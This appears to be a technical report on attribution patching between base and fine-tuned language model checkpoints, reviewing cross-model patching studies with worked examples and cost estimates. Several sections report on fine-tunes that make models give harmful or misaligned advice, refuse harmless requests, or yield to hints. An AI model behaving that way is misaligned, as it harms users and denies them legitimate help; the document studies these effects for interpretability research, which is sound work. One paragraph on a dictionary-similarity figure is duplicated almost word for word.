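# Gradient-based attribution patching between base and fine-tuned language models

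## What does it mean to patch one checkpoint into another?

Attribution patching between checkpoints estimates which parts of a language model carry a change in behaviour caused by fine-tuning. Developers first train a language model on a very large body of text, then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller, more targeted set of examples or on people's ratings of its answers. A checkpoint is a saved set of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The method uses the base checkpoint, saved before fine-tuning, and the fine-tuned checkpoint, saved after it.

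The direct way to find the responsible parts is to copy one part's output from one checkpoint into the other while both process the same text, then check whether the answer changes. Attribution patching approximates this experiment with less compute.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers. Several dozen layers then update these vectors in turn. The vector at each position can draw on earlier positions but not on later ones, and the answer comes from the last position after the final layer (Laubrock, 2026, *Represented but misread*).

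Researchers call the vector at each position the residual stream, and it is a running sum. Each layer has an attention block and an MLP block (for "multi-layer perceptron"). Each block takes the stream as input, computes a new vector and adds it back in. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the stream after layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right),$$

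where $h_0$ is the vector the token started with. (They leave out the normalisation steps that rescale the stream before each block.) Because blocks only ever add, what layer 3 contributes is still in the sum when layer 30 does its work.

An attention block consists of several heads, and its output is the sum of theirs. For each position, a head assigns weights to that position and the earlier ones, then sums information from them using those weights. Only the heads move information between positions. An MLP works on each position separately. It expands the vector into a much longer list of numbers, passes each number through a nonlinear function, and shrinks the list back to the original size. Each entry in the long list is called a neuron.

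A component is any part of the model that the researcher scores as a unit, such as an attention head, a whole MLP layer or a single neuron. Its activation is the vector or number it outputs at a given token in a given prompt.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by an output matrix to get one number, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. To get probabilities, it exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of the exponentials. That sum is the same for every token, so the difference between two tokens' logits equals the difference between their log probabilities, which is convenient when only two answers matter.

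### What fine-tuning does to the weights

Full fine-tuning starts from the base weights and adjusts all of them. The common alternative that trains far fewer parameters is low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA*. It freezes a weight matrix $W_0$ of size $d \times k$ and trains a correction $BA$, where $B$ is $d \times r$, $A$ is $r \times k$, and the rank $r$ is far smaller than $d$ or $k$. They found that a rank of one or two could be enough for GPT-3, which has a width of 12,288. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the base model. After training, one can add the correction to the frozen weights. The result, $W = W_0 + BA$, has the same shape as $W_0$, so the heads and neurons of a merged LoRA checkpoint correspond one for one to those of its base.

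In a reinforcement-learning comparison, *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that LoRA changed the weights about one-seventh as much as full fine-tuning did. LoRA also left the embedding and output matrices bit-for-bit identical to the base model's, while full fine-tuning changed both. If the output matrix has changed, the two checkpoints give different logits even for the same final vector, and copying activations cannot transfer that part of the change.

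A component's activations can also differ between two checkpoints when its weights are the same. Hu and colleagues, for example, trained corrections only for the attention weights and left the MLPs frozen. The MLPs' activations still shift because their inputs do.

### Patching with two prompts

Activation patching began as a technique for a single model. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain it in *How to use and interpret activation patching* with a clean prompt, "The Colosseum is in", and a corrupted prompt, "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on the clean prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the corrupted prompt but overwrites one component's activation with the saved one. The later layers compute as usual from the altered state. If the logit of "Rome" rises relative to that of "Paris", the patched component carries some information about which landmark the prompt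 names. The researcher repeats this for each component.

The metric is the number the researcher watches, here the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris". Exact patching means making the replacement and rerunning the later layers, rather than estimating the effect.

The choice of prompts determines what the experiment can find. Both sentences are in English and call for a location, so the experiment does not detect components that respond only to those shared features. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would instead show where the model represents the language.

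### Patching with two checkpoints

Cross-model activation patching holds the text fixed and varies the model. Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, introduced it in a study of how models keep track of which object is in which box. Both checkpoints process the same prompt. The donor is the model that supplies an activation, and the recipient is the model that runs with the copy in place. Write $a_c^D(x)$ for the activation of component $c$ in the donor on prompt $x$, and $m_R(x)$ for the metric in the untouched recipient. The effect of the patch is

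$$E_c(x) = m_R\big(x \mid a_c \leftarrow a_c^D(x)\big) - m_R(x).$$

The activation difference is the donor's activation minus the recipient's, for the same component, prompt and token. The patch changes nothing where this difference is zero.

The rest of this report uses an invented example. Suppose a developer takes a base model and fine-tunes a copy on people's ratings of its moral verdicts about everyday acts, so that training favours the verdicts they approve of. The developer then gives both checkpoints the prompt "Reading a friend's diary without asking is" and compares the continuations "wrong" and "fine". The metric is the logit of "wrong" minus the logit of "fine". Suppose it is −1 in the base model, which makes "fine" nearly three times as probable as "wrong", and 3 in the fine-tuned model, which makes "wrong" about twenty times as probable as "fine". The gap to explain is 4. If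 copying one head's activation from the fine-tuned model into the base model raises the base model's metric from −1 to 1, that activation is enough to close half the gap.

Two real experiments are similar to this one. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) uses 73 pairs of prompts ending in "is morally", with "justified" and "wrong" as possible answers, but it copies head outputs between two prompts within one model. *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli, 2025) patches between two checkpoints. It has the model rate, from 0 to 10, how intentional a side effect was in scenarios where somebody knowingly causes a good or a bad one. It then copies the pretrained model's residual stream into the fine-tuned model, one layer at a time, on the same scenario, and measures the gap in average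 rating between bad and good side effects.

When patching between two checkpoints, a high score means that fine-tuning changed a component's output in a way that affects the metric, whereas a high score between two prompts means that the component responds to a difference in wording. For example, a head that carries the word "diary" to the end of the sentence identically before and after fine-tuning scores zero, even though neither model could judge the act without it.

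A component can also score high when training made the relevant change elsewhere. A head in layer 20 of the donor, for example, has an activation that carries forward the differences from the donor's first nineteen layers. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make this their main criticism of activation-based evidence between checkpoints. They argue that a component can look decisive because it combines signals from earlier layers, even though its own weights contribute little. They propose weight patching, which copies a component's weights instead of its activation.

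### Enough for the behaviour, or needed for it?

Either checkpoint can be the donor. Copying from the fine-tuned model into the base tests whether a component's new activation is enough to produce the behaviour, while copying in the other direction tests whether the behaviour depends on that activation. The two experiments often aren't mirror images, and a toy calculation shows why.

In a simple example, two heads, A and B, are in the same layer, so patching one cannot affect the other. Each has the value 0 in the base model and 1 in the fine-tuned model. The metric depends on them in one of three ways, all of which give −1 in the base model and 3 in the fine-tuned model.

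| How the heads combine | Metric | Patch A, fine-tuned into base | Patch A, base into fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are needed | −1 + 4AB | 0 | −4 |
| Either is enough | −1 + 4·max(A, B) | +4 | 0 |
| Their effects add | −1 + 2A + 2B | +2 | −2 |

When both heads are needed, patching A into the base model has no effect, because B is still in its old state. When either head is enough, patching A into the fine-tuned model has no effect, because B is enough on its own. The two directions agree only in the additive case. Heimersheim and Nanda make the same argument with AND and OR gates for two prompts in one model. They connect the OR case to backup heads, which researchers have observed doing little until another head fails and then taking over part of its work. In one measurement they cite, the backup compensated for about 70% of the lost effect. A researcher who patched only from base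 into fine-tuned could badly underestimate the importance of a head with such a backup.

*Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) gives a clear example, again within one model. The model's task is to copy the last item of a list. Removing the second layer's attention left this ability largely intact, yet restoring that attention's inputs from a clean run was enough to recover full accuracy on a corrupted run. The first layer had already written the answer into the residual stream, so the second layer could perform the task but wasn't needed for it.

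*KV-Cache Patching* (Loos and Eberle, 2026) provides the best evidence on how often the two directions of patching between checkpoints disagree. They trained LoRA fine-tunes of three models on 12 tasks and swapped the key-value cache, the stored record of earlier tokens that attention uses, in both directions between the base and fine-tuned models. The two directions agreed for most tasks. For habits such as always replying in German or refusing harmless requests, patching the fine-tuned cache into the base model produced the behaviour, and patching the base cache into the fine-tuned model mostly removed it. For skills such as extracting structured records, the fine-tuned cache was generally neither sufficient nor necessary.

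There were exceptions of both kinds. On a Llama model, the cache was enough to produce step-by-step reasoning, but the fine-tuned model kept reasoning that way without it. This result is harder to interpret because the base model already reasoned step by step at a noticeable rate. On a Qwen model, harmful advice required both the fine-tuned cache and the fine-tuned weights when the exchange left out the last prompt token. A cache covers every layer at once, so this agreement may not hold for single heads, where other components can compensate much more easily.

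A successful patch into the base model is thus weaker evidence than it looks. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) objects to the habit of reporting such a result as the discovery of "the" mechanism, since other components might have worked equally well, and recommends testing both directions. Even the reverse patch shows something narrower here than the word "necessary" suggests. It restores the head's old state rather than removing the head, so it tests whether the behavior depends on what fine-tuning changed about the head.

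### What the exchange takes for granted

The two checkpoints must have the same architecture, or there is no matching component to copy into. They must also receive the same tokens, so that position 7 in the donor corresponds to position 7 in the recipient.

That second requirement causes trouble with chat models. Developers usually train an assistant on text wrapped in a chat template, a set of special tokens that mark where each user and assistant turn begins and ends. The base model may never have learned these tokens. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that the base version of Qwen3-1.7B produced gibberish when given chat-formatted prompts. *Enhancing Diffusion Language Models with Autoregressive Post-Training Weights* (2026) reports that the vectors for the chat markers in one 8-billion-parameter base model are exactly zero, because only the later instruction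 stage trains them.

One solution is to use the same template for both models. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (2026) applies the instruction-tuned model's template to the base model where the two templates differ or the base has none, and reads the logits without generating text. Laubrock instead gives both checkpoints the same plain prompt, and marks any comparison of a plain base prompt with a chat-formatted one as confounded.

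The plain prompt is fairer to the base model than the template, but dropping the template may remove the positions where the fine-tuning has its effect. Loos and Eberle found that template and system-prompt tokens accounted for a disproportionate share of the effect in their fine-tunes. For the diary example, the plain sentence is the safer start, provided that the fine-tuned model still outputs "wrong" without its template.

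The last and least visible assumption is that a direction in the donor's activation space means roughly the same thing in the recipient's. We would have no reason to expect this of two models trained separately from different random starting points, even if their architectures were identical. A fine-tuned model starts from the base model's weights, so the assumption has a good chance of holding. Prakash and colleagues still found it notable that the activations were compatible, because fine-tuning could have moved the information into different subspaces.

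In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fully fine-tuned a small Gemma model on four separate tasks and compared its activations before and after. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, stayed at 0.96 or above in all three layers examined. At 0.96, two vectors of equal length are still about 16 degrees apart, and their difference is 28% as long as either vector.

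Chopra also rewrote the activations as combinations of a few features from a large learned dictionary, and the similarity measured this way fell as low as 0.56 in the last of those layers. I would not rely heavily on the lower figure to judge whether patching works, because the dictionary came from the original model and its features activate only above a threshold, so a modest shift in the activations can turn many of them on or off.

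The lower figure may be an unreliable measure of how well patching works, because the dictionary came from the original model and each feature turns on only above a threshold, so a modest shift can turn many features on or off.

It is better to test the exchange itself. Laubrock joined the lower layers of one checkpoint to the upper layers of another and measured how well the resulting hybrids still predicted ordinary text. Laubrock also ran the hybrids on factual statements that both checkpoints judged alike, where a harmless exchange should change little. A hybrid can also score outside the range of the two originals. In the diary example, where the two checkpoints score −1 and 3, a patched base model might score 5 or −3. The foreign activation may have disrupted the recipient, or the copied head may push strongly towards "wrong" and some other fine-tuned component, absent from the base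 model, may normally counteract it.

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) controls for disruption in a study of arithmetic. It copies states between checkpoints from a problem with a different carried digit, then subtracts the effect of copying states from the same problem. The difference is the effect of the digit, without the disruption from copying between models. This control is not available for the diary example, where the experiment itself consists of copying states for the same text. The result therefore combines the effect of fine-tuning with the disruption.

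### Why the cost grows so fast

For each prompt, exact patching takes one run of the donor to save its activations, one run of the untouched recipient, and one patched run of the recipient for every component. With $N$ components and $P$ prompts, that makes $P(N+2)$ runs. Suppose the moral-feedback model has 32 layers with 32 heads each. Counting each MLP layer as one component, there are 1,056 components, and 500 prompts require 529,000 runs. Testing both directions roughly doubles the number of runs. Restarting each run from the patched layer saves some computation, but the number of patches stays the same.

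Scoring each head separately at each token multiplies the number of runs by the length of the prompt. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* gives the example of GPT-2 XL, an older and fairly small model, where 1,200 heads and a prompt of 100 tokens require 120,000 runs for a single pair of prompts. Patching individual neurons requires far more. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and token in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla on one prompt of 1,024 tokens, and averaging over many prompts multiplies that number again. Both calculations concern two prompts in one model, but they also apply to two checkpoints, since each patch still needs its own run of the recipient. Attribution patching avoids running every patch separately by estimating the effects from activation differences and a gradient.

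## What have exact patches between checkpoints found?

An estimate that saves compute is useful only if it agrees with the exact patches it replaces. Researchers have run a fair number of exact patches between checkpoints. Most of these experiments copy a group of components chosen beforehand, and only a few patch every component in turn.

### Heads behind an improved or damaged skill

Prakash and colleagues ran the earliest of these experiments. Their prompts list the contents of seven boxes, with sentences such as "The apple is in box F", and end with "Box F contains the". Llama-7B gives the right object 66% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. Two versions of it fine-tuned on arithmetic, Goat-7B (with LoRA) and FLoat-7B (without), both reach 82%, although their training data did not involve boxes.

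Patching between two prompts within Llama-7B first identified 72 heads that perform the task. One group, the "value fetchers", attends from the last token to the correct object and copies it. Another, the "position transmitters", supplies the fetchers with the object's position. The same 72 heads also accounted for most of the arithmetic models' performance on the task. With every other head's output fixed at its average, these models reached 73% and 72% accuracy.

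The next experiment copied the activations of one group of heads at a time from Goat or FLoat into Llama-7B on the same prompt. Patching the value fetchers alone raised Llama-7B to the full accuracy of the fine-tuned models, and patching the position transmitters alone produced a substantial part of the gain. The two effects add up to more than the whole improvement, probably because the fine-tuned model's value fetchers had already received better position information from its position transmitters, so both patches carry some of the same change. All the patches went into the base model, so they don't show whether the fine-tuned models depend on these heads.

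In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) applied the idea to GPT-2 small, which has only 144 heads. The model completes sentences such as "When Mark and Rebecca went to the garden, Mark gave flowers to". The metric is the logit of the correct name minus that of the repeated name, which averages 3.55 in the original model. Three epochs of fine-tuning on correct examples raised it to 11.56. Five epochs on corrupted examples, in which the repeated name was the answer, lowered it to −11.06.

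Chhabra and colleagues then copied attention patterns, one head at a time, from each fine-tuned model into the original. An attention pattern is how much a head attends to each earlier position, so this patch changes which positions the head draws from, while the original model's weights still determine what it copies from them. Patterns from the correctly trained model improved the performance of the heads already known to carry out the task. Patterns from the corrupted model had their largest effects in those same heads, though a few others also mattered.

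This is an easy case for a gradient-based scan because the model is small, the answer is one token, and earlier work had already mapped the relevant heads.

### Five heads in misaligned models

A harder case is emergent misalignment, where training on one narrow kind of harmful advice makes a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one each on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous extreme-sports recommendations. Their base checkpoint was already an instruction-tuned assistant.

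One study patched each of the 368 heads below layer 23 from the fine-tuned model into the base model, one at a time, on 50 prompts, for a total of 18,400 patched runs per fine-tune. Each head was scored by how far it moved the base model's internal state towards a direction associated with misaligned answers. Three heads, two in layer 21 and one in layer 18, were in the top five for all three fine-tunes, and every pair of fine-tunes had seven of their top ten heads in common.

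Haseeb and Tahir then reversed the patch. As each fine-tuned model generated its answers, they replaced the outputs of its top five heads with the base model's outputs at every token. As a control, they did the same with ten random sets of five heads from the same layers.

| Share of answers judged misaligned | Medical | Finance | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model, unpatched | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.7% |
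| Top five heads reverted to base | 22.9% | 12.5% | 11.1% |
| Five random heads reverted to base (average) | 33.5% | 55.3% | 42.6% |

The selected heads did better than all ten random sets in each model, and the answers stayed as coherent as before. The finance and sports results are strong, but the medical result is less certain because its advantage over random heads was 10.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.7 to 20.2. Each percentage in the table's first two rows comes from 144 answers to only nine prompts.

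Copying the same heads into the base model had a smaller effect. Judging by the averages Haseeb and Tahir report, the five heads together moved the base model's internal state 22% of the way to the fine-tuned state for medical advice, 48% for finance and 52% for sports. One random set of five heads moved it 3% to 5% of the way.

The three shared heads also seem to do similar jobs in the three models. When Haseeb and Tahir copied the heads' activations from one fine-tune into another, the copied activations had 59% to 119% as much effect on the recipient's preference for fixed misaligned answers as its own activations did. However, all three fine-tunes started from the same weights and used the same random seed for the optimiser, so independent training runs might agree less.

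The results also don't show that training changed these particular heads. The heads all lie in layers 17 to 22, just below the point of measurement, and may only be passing on differences from earlier layers. Sun and colleagues raise this objection, and Haseeb and Tahir acknowledge that it applies here.

### Neurons and preference training

The main evidence on neurons is from 2024 and concerns direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely than the other. In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma, each with about 7 billion parameters, to be less harmful. They ranked neurons by how much their activations changed, regardless of how the change affected the answer.

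To test the ranking, they let a less safe checkpoint write an answer while the DPO checkpoint processed the same text. At each new token, they copied the top-ranked neurons' activations from the DPO checkpoint into the less safe one. Patching about 20,000 neurons, between 3% and 6% of the total, was enough to produce a large effect. With the instruction-tuned checkpoint as recipient, their harm scores imply that the patch closed 102% of the gap to the DPO model for Llama 2, 97% for Mistral and 81% for Gemma. With the pretrained model as recipient, it closed about two-thirds of the gap in each family. Patching random neurons, matched by layer, had no effect.

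Their training method made this result more likely because it could only rescale activations inside the MLPs, so whatever DPO changed had to appear in the neurons. Ordinary fine-tuning also changes the attention heads.

*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) tested a more specific claim, that DPO reduces toxic language by damping a few neurons that promote it. The researchers set the 256 neurons whose outputs pointed most strongly in a "toxic" direction to their average activations in the DPO-trained model. This reproduced 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 Medium, 16.5% in Mistral-7B, 3.1% in Llama-3.1-8B and 2.5% in Gemma-2-2B.

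They then patched every neuron whose change during DPO had reduced the toxic signal, which was just over half of all MLP neurons. This produced 121% of DPO's effect on toxicity scores in GPT-2 Medium, 117% in Mistral, 94% in Gemma and 85% in Llama. DPO's effect was the net result of many small changes in both directions, and the patch left out those that had increased the toxic signal, so results above 100% are unsurprising.

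These two studies conflict less than they appear to, because they selected neurons differently. Yang and colleagues chose their 256 neurons by what they write, whereas Chen and colleagues chose 20,000 by how much their activations had changed. A neuron can write something highly toxic even if its activation hardly changes during training. The failure of the 256 is therefore weak evidence about whether a better-chosen few per cent of neurons would have worked.

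### Patches that cover whole layers

Raimondi and colleagues found that fine-tuned versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma rated harmful side effects as more intentional than beneficial ones. The bias was much weaker in the pretrained models, and patching their residual stream into just one critical layer of the fine-tuned models eliminated the bias.

Because the residual stream is a running sum, replacing it at one layer reverts hundreds of heads and all the MLPs below it. The result is a hybrid with the pretrained model's lower layers and the fine-tuned model's upper ones, so the patch locates the effect less precisely than "one layer" suggests. The difference in ratings would also vanish if the hybrid could no longer tell the scenarios apart.

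In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) study how a hint such as "I think the answer is B" draws a model away from a correct answer. They compared a checkpoint saved after DPO with one saved after a final stage of reinforcement learning, which had made the model more susceptible to hints. They then ran each checkpoint with only its attention patterns in six middle layers replaced by the other's. In both Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, this moved each checkpoint's susceptibility 61% to 73% of the way to the other's level. We would expect such similar shifts in both directions if the effects of the attention patterns and of everything else roughly add.

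In Tulu, some random control sets of six layers moved susceptibility 63% to 74% of the way, as much as the chosen sets did. These controls were not a fair baseline because they all included layer 17, which contains an important head for acting on the hint. Gupta and colleagues noticed this and drew 20 new sets for each model, leaving out the layers already known to matter. None of the new sets moved susceptibility by as much as 30%.

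The same study shows that patching between prompts can give very different results from exchanging weights between checkpoints. Within one model, resetting eight heads to their outputs on the prompt without the hint reversed 69% to 92% of the switched answers, depending on the model. But copying the base model's query and output weights for such heads into an aligned model barely changed its behaviour. The heads are important for following hints, but those weights don't account for the difference between the checkpoints.

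### Where in the prompt the effect appears

The key-value cache experiments give the most detailed evidence on which token positions matter. Loos and Eberle built up the patched cache one token at a time and measured how close the recipient's next-token probabilities came to those of each checkpoint. For several of the trained habits on Qwen2.5-7B, much of the shift in these probabilities occurred within the system prompt and the chat template. The user's words usually added little, but the last prompt token added another shift, which was especially large for dispositions such as giving harmful advice.

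The pattern was even clearer on Qwen3.5-4B, run without a system prompt. For habits and dispositions, copying the fine-tuned model's cache up to the end of the user's text moved the base model's output only 2% to 17% of the way toward the fine-tuned model's. Nearly all the rest of the shift came from the nine template tokens just before the answer. Loos and Eberle point out that the influential tokens are identical in every training example, which would make them a convenient place for fine-tuning to store a general instruction.

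How much behaviour the fine-tuned cache transfers to the base model depends on what the fine-tuned model learned. On Qwen2.5, the model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time, and the base model never did. With the fine-tuned cache at every token, the base model gave misaligned answers 4.8% of the time. When the task was extracting structured records, the base model never succeeded with the fine-tuned prompt cache, even when the fine-tuning had used a learning rate ten times higher.

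The learning rate did matter for the reverse patch. A model trained at the default rate to reply in German stopped doing so when it received the base model's prompt cache. At ten times that rate, it still replied in German 64% of the time, and full fine-tuning at the default rate gave about the same figure. Copying the fine-tuned cache into the base model worked over almost the whole range of learning rates. The training recipe can therefore change whether a behaviour depends on a given set of activations, even when the behaviour looks the same.

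Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, reached a similar conclusion about template tokens with a different method. A crosscoder is a dictionary of features learned jointly from two checkpoints, in which each feature has a separate direction for the base and fine-tuned models. The researchers took the middle-layer activations of the base version of Gemma 2 2B, added features from the chat version, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They then measured how far the resulting predictions still were from the chat model's, using the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same.

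Adding all the features reduced this divergence by 59% over whole answers and by 78% over the second to tenth tokens. Minder and colleagues also split the 3,176 features that looked most specific to the chat model into two equal halves, ranked by specificity. The more specific half reduced the divergence over those early tokens by 50%, and the other half reduced it by only 6%. This supports the ranking, since both halves had the same number of features.

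A much simpler patch, which used the chat model's complete activation at the template tokens and the base model's activation everywhere else, did at least as well as the better half of the features. Over whole answers, the part of the chat activation that the dictionary did not reconstruct was slightly more effective than all the features together. Researchers who score only dictionary features could therefore miss much of what fine-tuning changed.

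Gupta and colleagues found a strong effect from patching only the last prompt token. They averaged the activation difference between an instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and its base at one layer, then added that average to the base model. On 120 prompts left out of the average, the patched base model followed the hint 87% of the time, compared with 78% for the instruction-tuned model. Adding a random direction instead did not increase hint-following. However, 45 of the 120 prompts shared a question with a prompt used for the average, so the test was only partly new. On questions without hints, the patched base model was 40% accurate and the instruction-tuned model 79%, so the patch did not reproduce the instruction-tuned model as a whole.

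### What a scan would have to detect

A scan of these models should score each token position separately, including those in the template. If a head has an effect at only nine tokens of a 100-token prompt, averaging over the prompt makes the effect look about eleven times smaller than it is at those nine. The last prompt token is especially important because the value fetchers work there and the cache experiments show a jump there.

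Most scores will be tiny. In the misaligned Qwen models, a random set of five heads accounted for 3% to 5% of the internal shift, or roughly 1% per head. Yang and colleagues' 256 toxic neurons accounted for 3.1% of DPO's effect in Llama, or about 0.01% each. In the diary example, where the gap between the checkpoints is 4, similar proportions would give scores of about 0.04 for an ordinary head and 0.0005 for a neuron.

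Effects that small are hard to measure even with exact patching. Many people run language models in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that can represent values between 16 and 32 only in steps of 0.125. If the logits fall in that range, rounding could hide the effect of a single neuron entirely. Exact patches that test a neuron scan therefore need higher precision, at least in the final layers, or need to cover many neurons at once.

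Adding up scores from single patches can't replace a joint patch, though. In the box-tracking study, the fetchers and transmitters shared part of their effect, so a sum would count that part twice. A ranking based on single patches into the base model would also miss a pair of heads that are both needed for an effect. The sign of each score also matters, because nearly half the neurons in the DPO experiments worked against the overall change. Ranking by absolute size would mix them with the neurons that produced it.

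Haseeb and Tahir's 368-head scan is probably the best existing target for a first comparison with gradient-based estimates. It includes an exact score for every head in three fine-tuned models, and patching the top five heads together shows that the top-ranked heads matter. A gradient-based estimate on the same prompts should recover at least the three shared heads.

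## How does one backward pass score every component?

Haseeb and Tahir's head scan took 18,400 patched runs for each fine-tuned model. Attribution patching replaces those runs with a gradient, a list of how fast the metric changes as each number in an activation changes. On the same 50 prompts, it would need 50 runs of each model and 50 backward passes through the base model, regardless of how many heads it scored.

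### From a patch to a slope

A patch moves one component's activation from the recipient's value to the donor's in a single jump. The derivation is easier if the move is gradual, which is how *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) sets it up for two prompts. The same setup works for two checkpoints. Let $\delta_c = a_c^D - a_c^R$ be the activation difference, and let $\varphi(t)$ be the recipient's metric after shifting component $c$ by $t\,\delta_c$ and recomputing the later layers. At $t=0$ the recipient is untouched and at $t=1$ the patch is complete, so the exact effect is $\varphi(1)-\varphi(0)$. Taylor's theorem gives

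$$\varphi(1) - \varphi(0) = \varphi'(0) + \tfrac{1}{2}\varphi''(\tau)$$

for some $\tau$ between 0 and 1. By the chain rule, the slope $\varphi'(0)$ is the dot product of the activation difference and the gradient of the recipient's metric. Attribution patching keeps the slope and drops the last term, which measures curvature. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) predicts the largest errors where that term dominates.

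With the base model (B) as recipient and the fine-tuned model (F) as donor, the score is

$$s_c^{F\to B}(x) = \big(a_c^F(x) - a_c^B(x)\big)\cdot \nabla_{a_c} m_B(x).$$

In the reverse direction it is

$$s_c^{B\to F}(x) = \big(a_c^B(x) - a_c^F(x)\big)\cdot \nabla_{a_c} m_F(x).$$

The first score estimates how much the base model's metric would rise if the fine-tuned model's activation replaced its own. The second estimates how the fine-tuned model's metric would change if the base model's activation were restored, so it is usually negative for a component that supports the new behaviour. Flipping the sign of the second score gives both formulas the same activation difference, so they differ only in which model the gradient comes from.

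### A worked example

Take a component whose activation consists of just two numbers. Suppose that on the prompt "Keeping a wallet found in the street is", the metric is −0.5 in the base model and 2.0 in the fine-tuned model, a gap of 2.5. The component's activation is (1.0, 0.5) in the base model and (1.4, 0.1) in the fine-tuned one, and the base model's gradient is (2.0, −0.5). The activation difference is (0.4, −0.4), so

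$$s = 0.4 \times 2.0 + (-0.4)\times(-0.5) = 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.0,$$

or 40% of the gap. The second number helps even though it fell, because the base model's metric rises when that number goes down. A difference of (0.1, 0.4) would have scored zero, since its two effects cancel.

Suppose the fine-tuned model's gradient is (1.0, −0.5). The reverse score is then −0.4 − 0.2 = −0.6, or 24% of the gap. Patching the new activation into the base model would help that model more than removing it would hurt the fine-tuned model, perhaps because another component now produces part of the same effect.

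A component scores high only when its activation difference and gradient are both large and point in compatible directions. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates this within one model, using prompts with "key" or "keys" as the subject. Many neurons may respond differently to the two words without affecting which verb the model chooses. Between checkpoints, the difference measures how fine-tuning changed a component's output, and the gradient measures how sensitive the recipient's answer is to that output. Chen and colleagues ranked safety neurons by the activation difference alone.

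### Why a single backward pass is enough

The backward pass is the same procedure that computes gradients during training. It starts at the metric and works towards the input, one block at a time. Number the attention and MLP blocks in order, and let $g_k$ be the gradient of the metric with respect to the residual stream after block $k$. Because each block adds its output to the stream,

$$g_{k-1} = g_k + J_k^{\top} g_k,$$

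where $J_k$ is a matrix describing how block $k$'s output responds to small changes in its input. The first term is the effect of a change that travels straight along the stream, and the second is its effect through block $k$.

When the backward pass reaches layer 3, it has already computed how a change in the residual stream would propagate through layers 4 to 32, and it reuses that result for every component in layer 3. This works because the gradient is always taken on the unpatched recipient model. Exact patching can't share work this way, since each patch changes the later layers' activations.

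All the heads in an attention block write to the same stream, so they share one gradient vector per token. A neuron's activation is a single number, and its gradient is the dot product of $g$ after its MLP block and the neuron's output weight vector.

### Running the scan

For each prompt, the procedure is as follows.

1. Run the donor and save every component's activation at every token.
2. Run the recipient on the same tokens, save the same activations and compute the metric.
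3. Run backward from the recipient's metric and save the gradient for each activation.
4. Subtract the recipient's activations from the donor's, and take the dot product with the gradient for each component and token.
5. Add up each component's scores over the tokens.

Attribution patching multiplies the difference by the gradient on each prompt, then averages the products over prompts. Multiplying the average difference by the average gradient can give a different score. For example, if a neuron's difference and gradient are both 1 on half the prompts and both −1 on the rest, it scores 1 on every prompt, but both averages are zero, so their product is zero.

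Nanda counts a backward pass as about two forward passes, so one prompt takes roughly as much compute as four forward passes. For the moral-feedback model, 500 prompts would take the equivalent of 2,000 forward passes, compared with 529,000 for exact patching. Scoring the reverse direction too would need only one more backward pass per prompt, because both models have already run forward. The total would then be about 3,000, compared with more than a million for exact patching in both directions.

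Finer scans save even more computation. Nanda estimates a 30,000-fold speedup for scanning the heads of GPT-2 XL at each of 100 tokens. The template tokens, which accounted for so much of the effect in the cache experiments, can be scored separately with almost no extra computation.

The only timings from a pair of checkpoints are for a related score based on weights. Sun and colleagues multiply each weight's change during fine-tuning by the gradient with respect to that weight. Ranking the neurons of Llama-3.1-8B took about 5 seconds with this score, compared with more than five and a half days with exact weight patching. Ranking the heads took 4.6 seconds, compared with 18 minutes.

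Two checks catch most programming mistakes. If the same checkpoint serves as both donor and recipient, every score must be zero. Loos and Eberle similarly note that patching a model's cache into itself changes nothing. If the metric is computed only at the last token, every component in the final layer must score zero at all earlier tokens, because no later attention block can carry its output to the last token.

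The estimate avoids subtracting two nearly equal metrics, which hides small effects in exact patching, but it still subtracts two activations, so rounding can also hide small changes. Between 1 and 2, bfloat16 has steps of about 0.008, so a neuron that moved from 1.000 to 1.003 appears unchanged. Running both forward passes in higher precision solves this, but converting the saved activations afterwards does not.

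### Holding two models in memory

An 8-billion-parameter model takes about 16 GB at two bytes per weight, so keeping both checkpoints loaded takes 32 GB before any activations. The recipient's intermediate results must also be stored for the backward pass. Gradients for the weights are not needed, and switching them off saves up to 16 GB.

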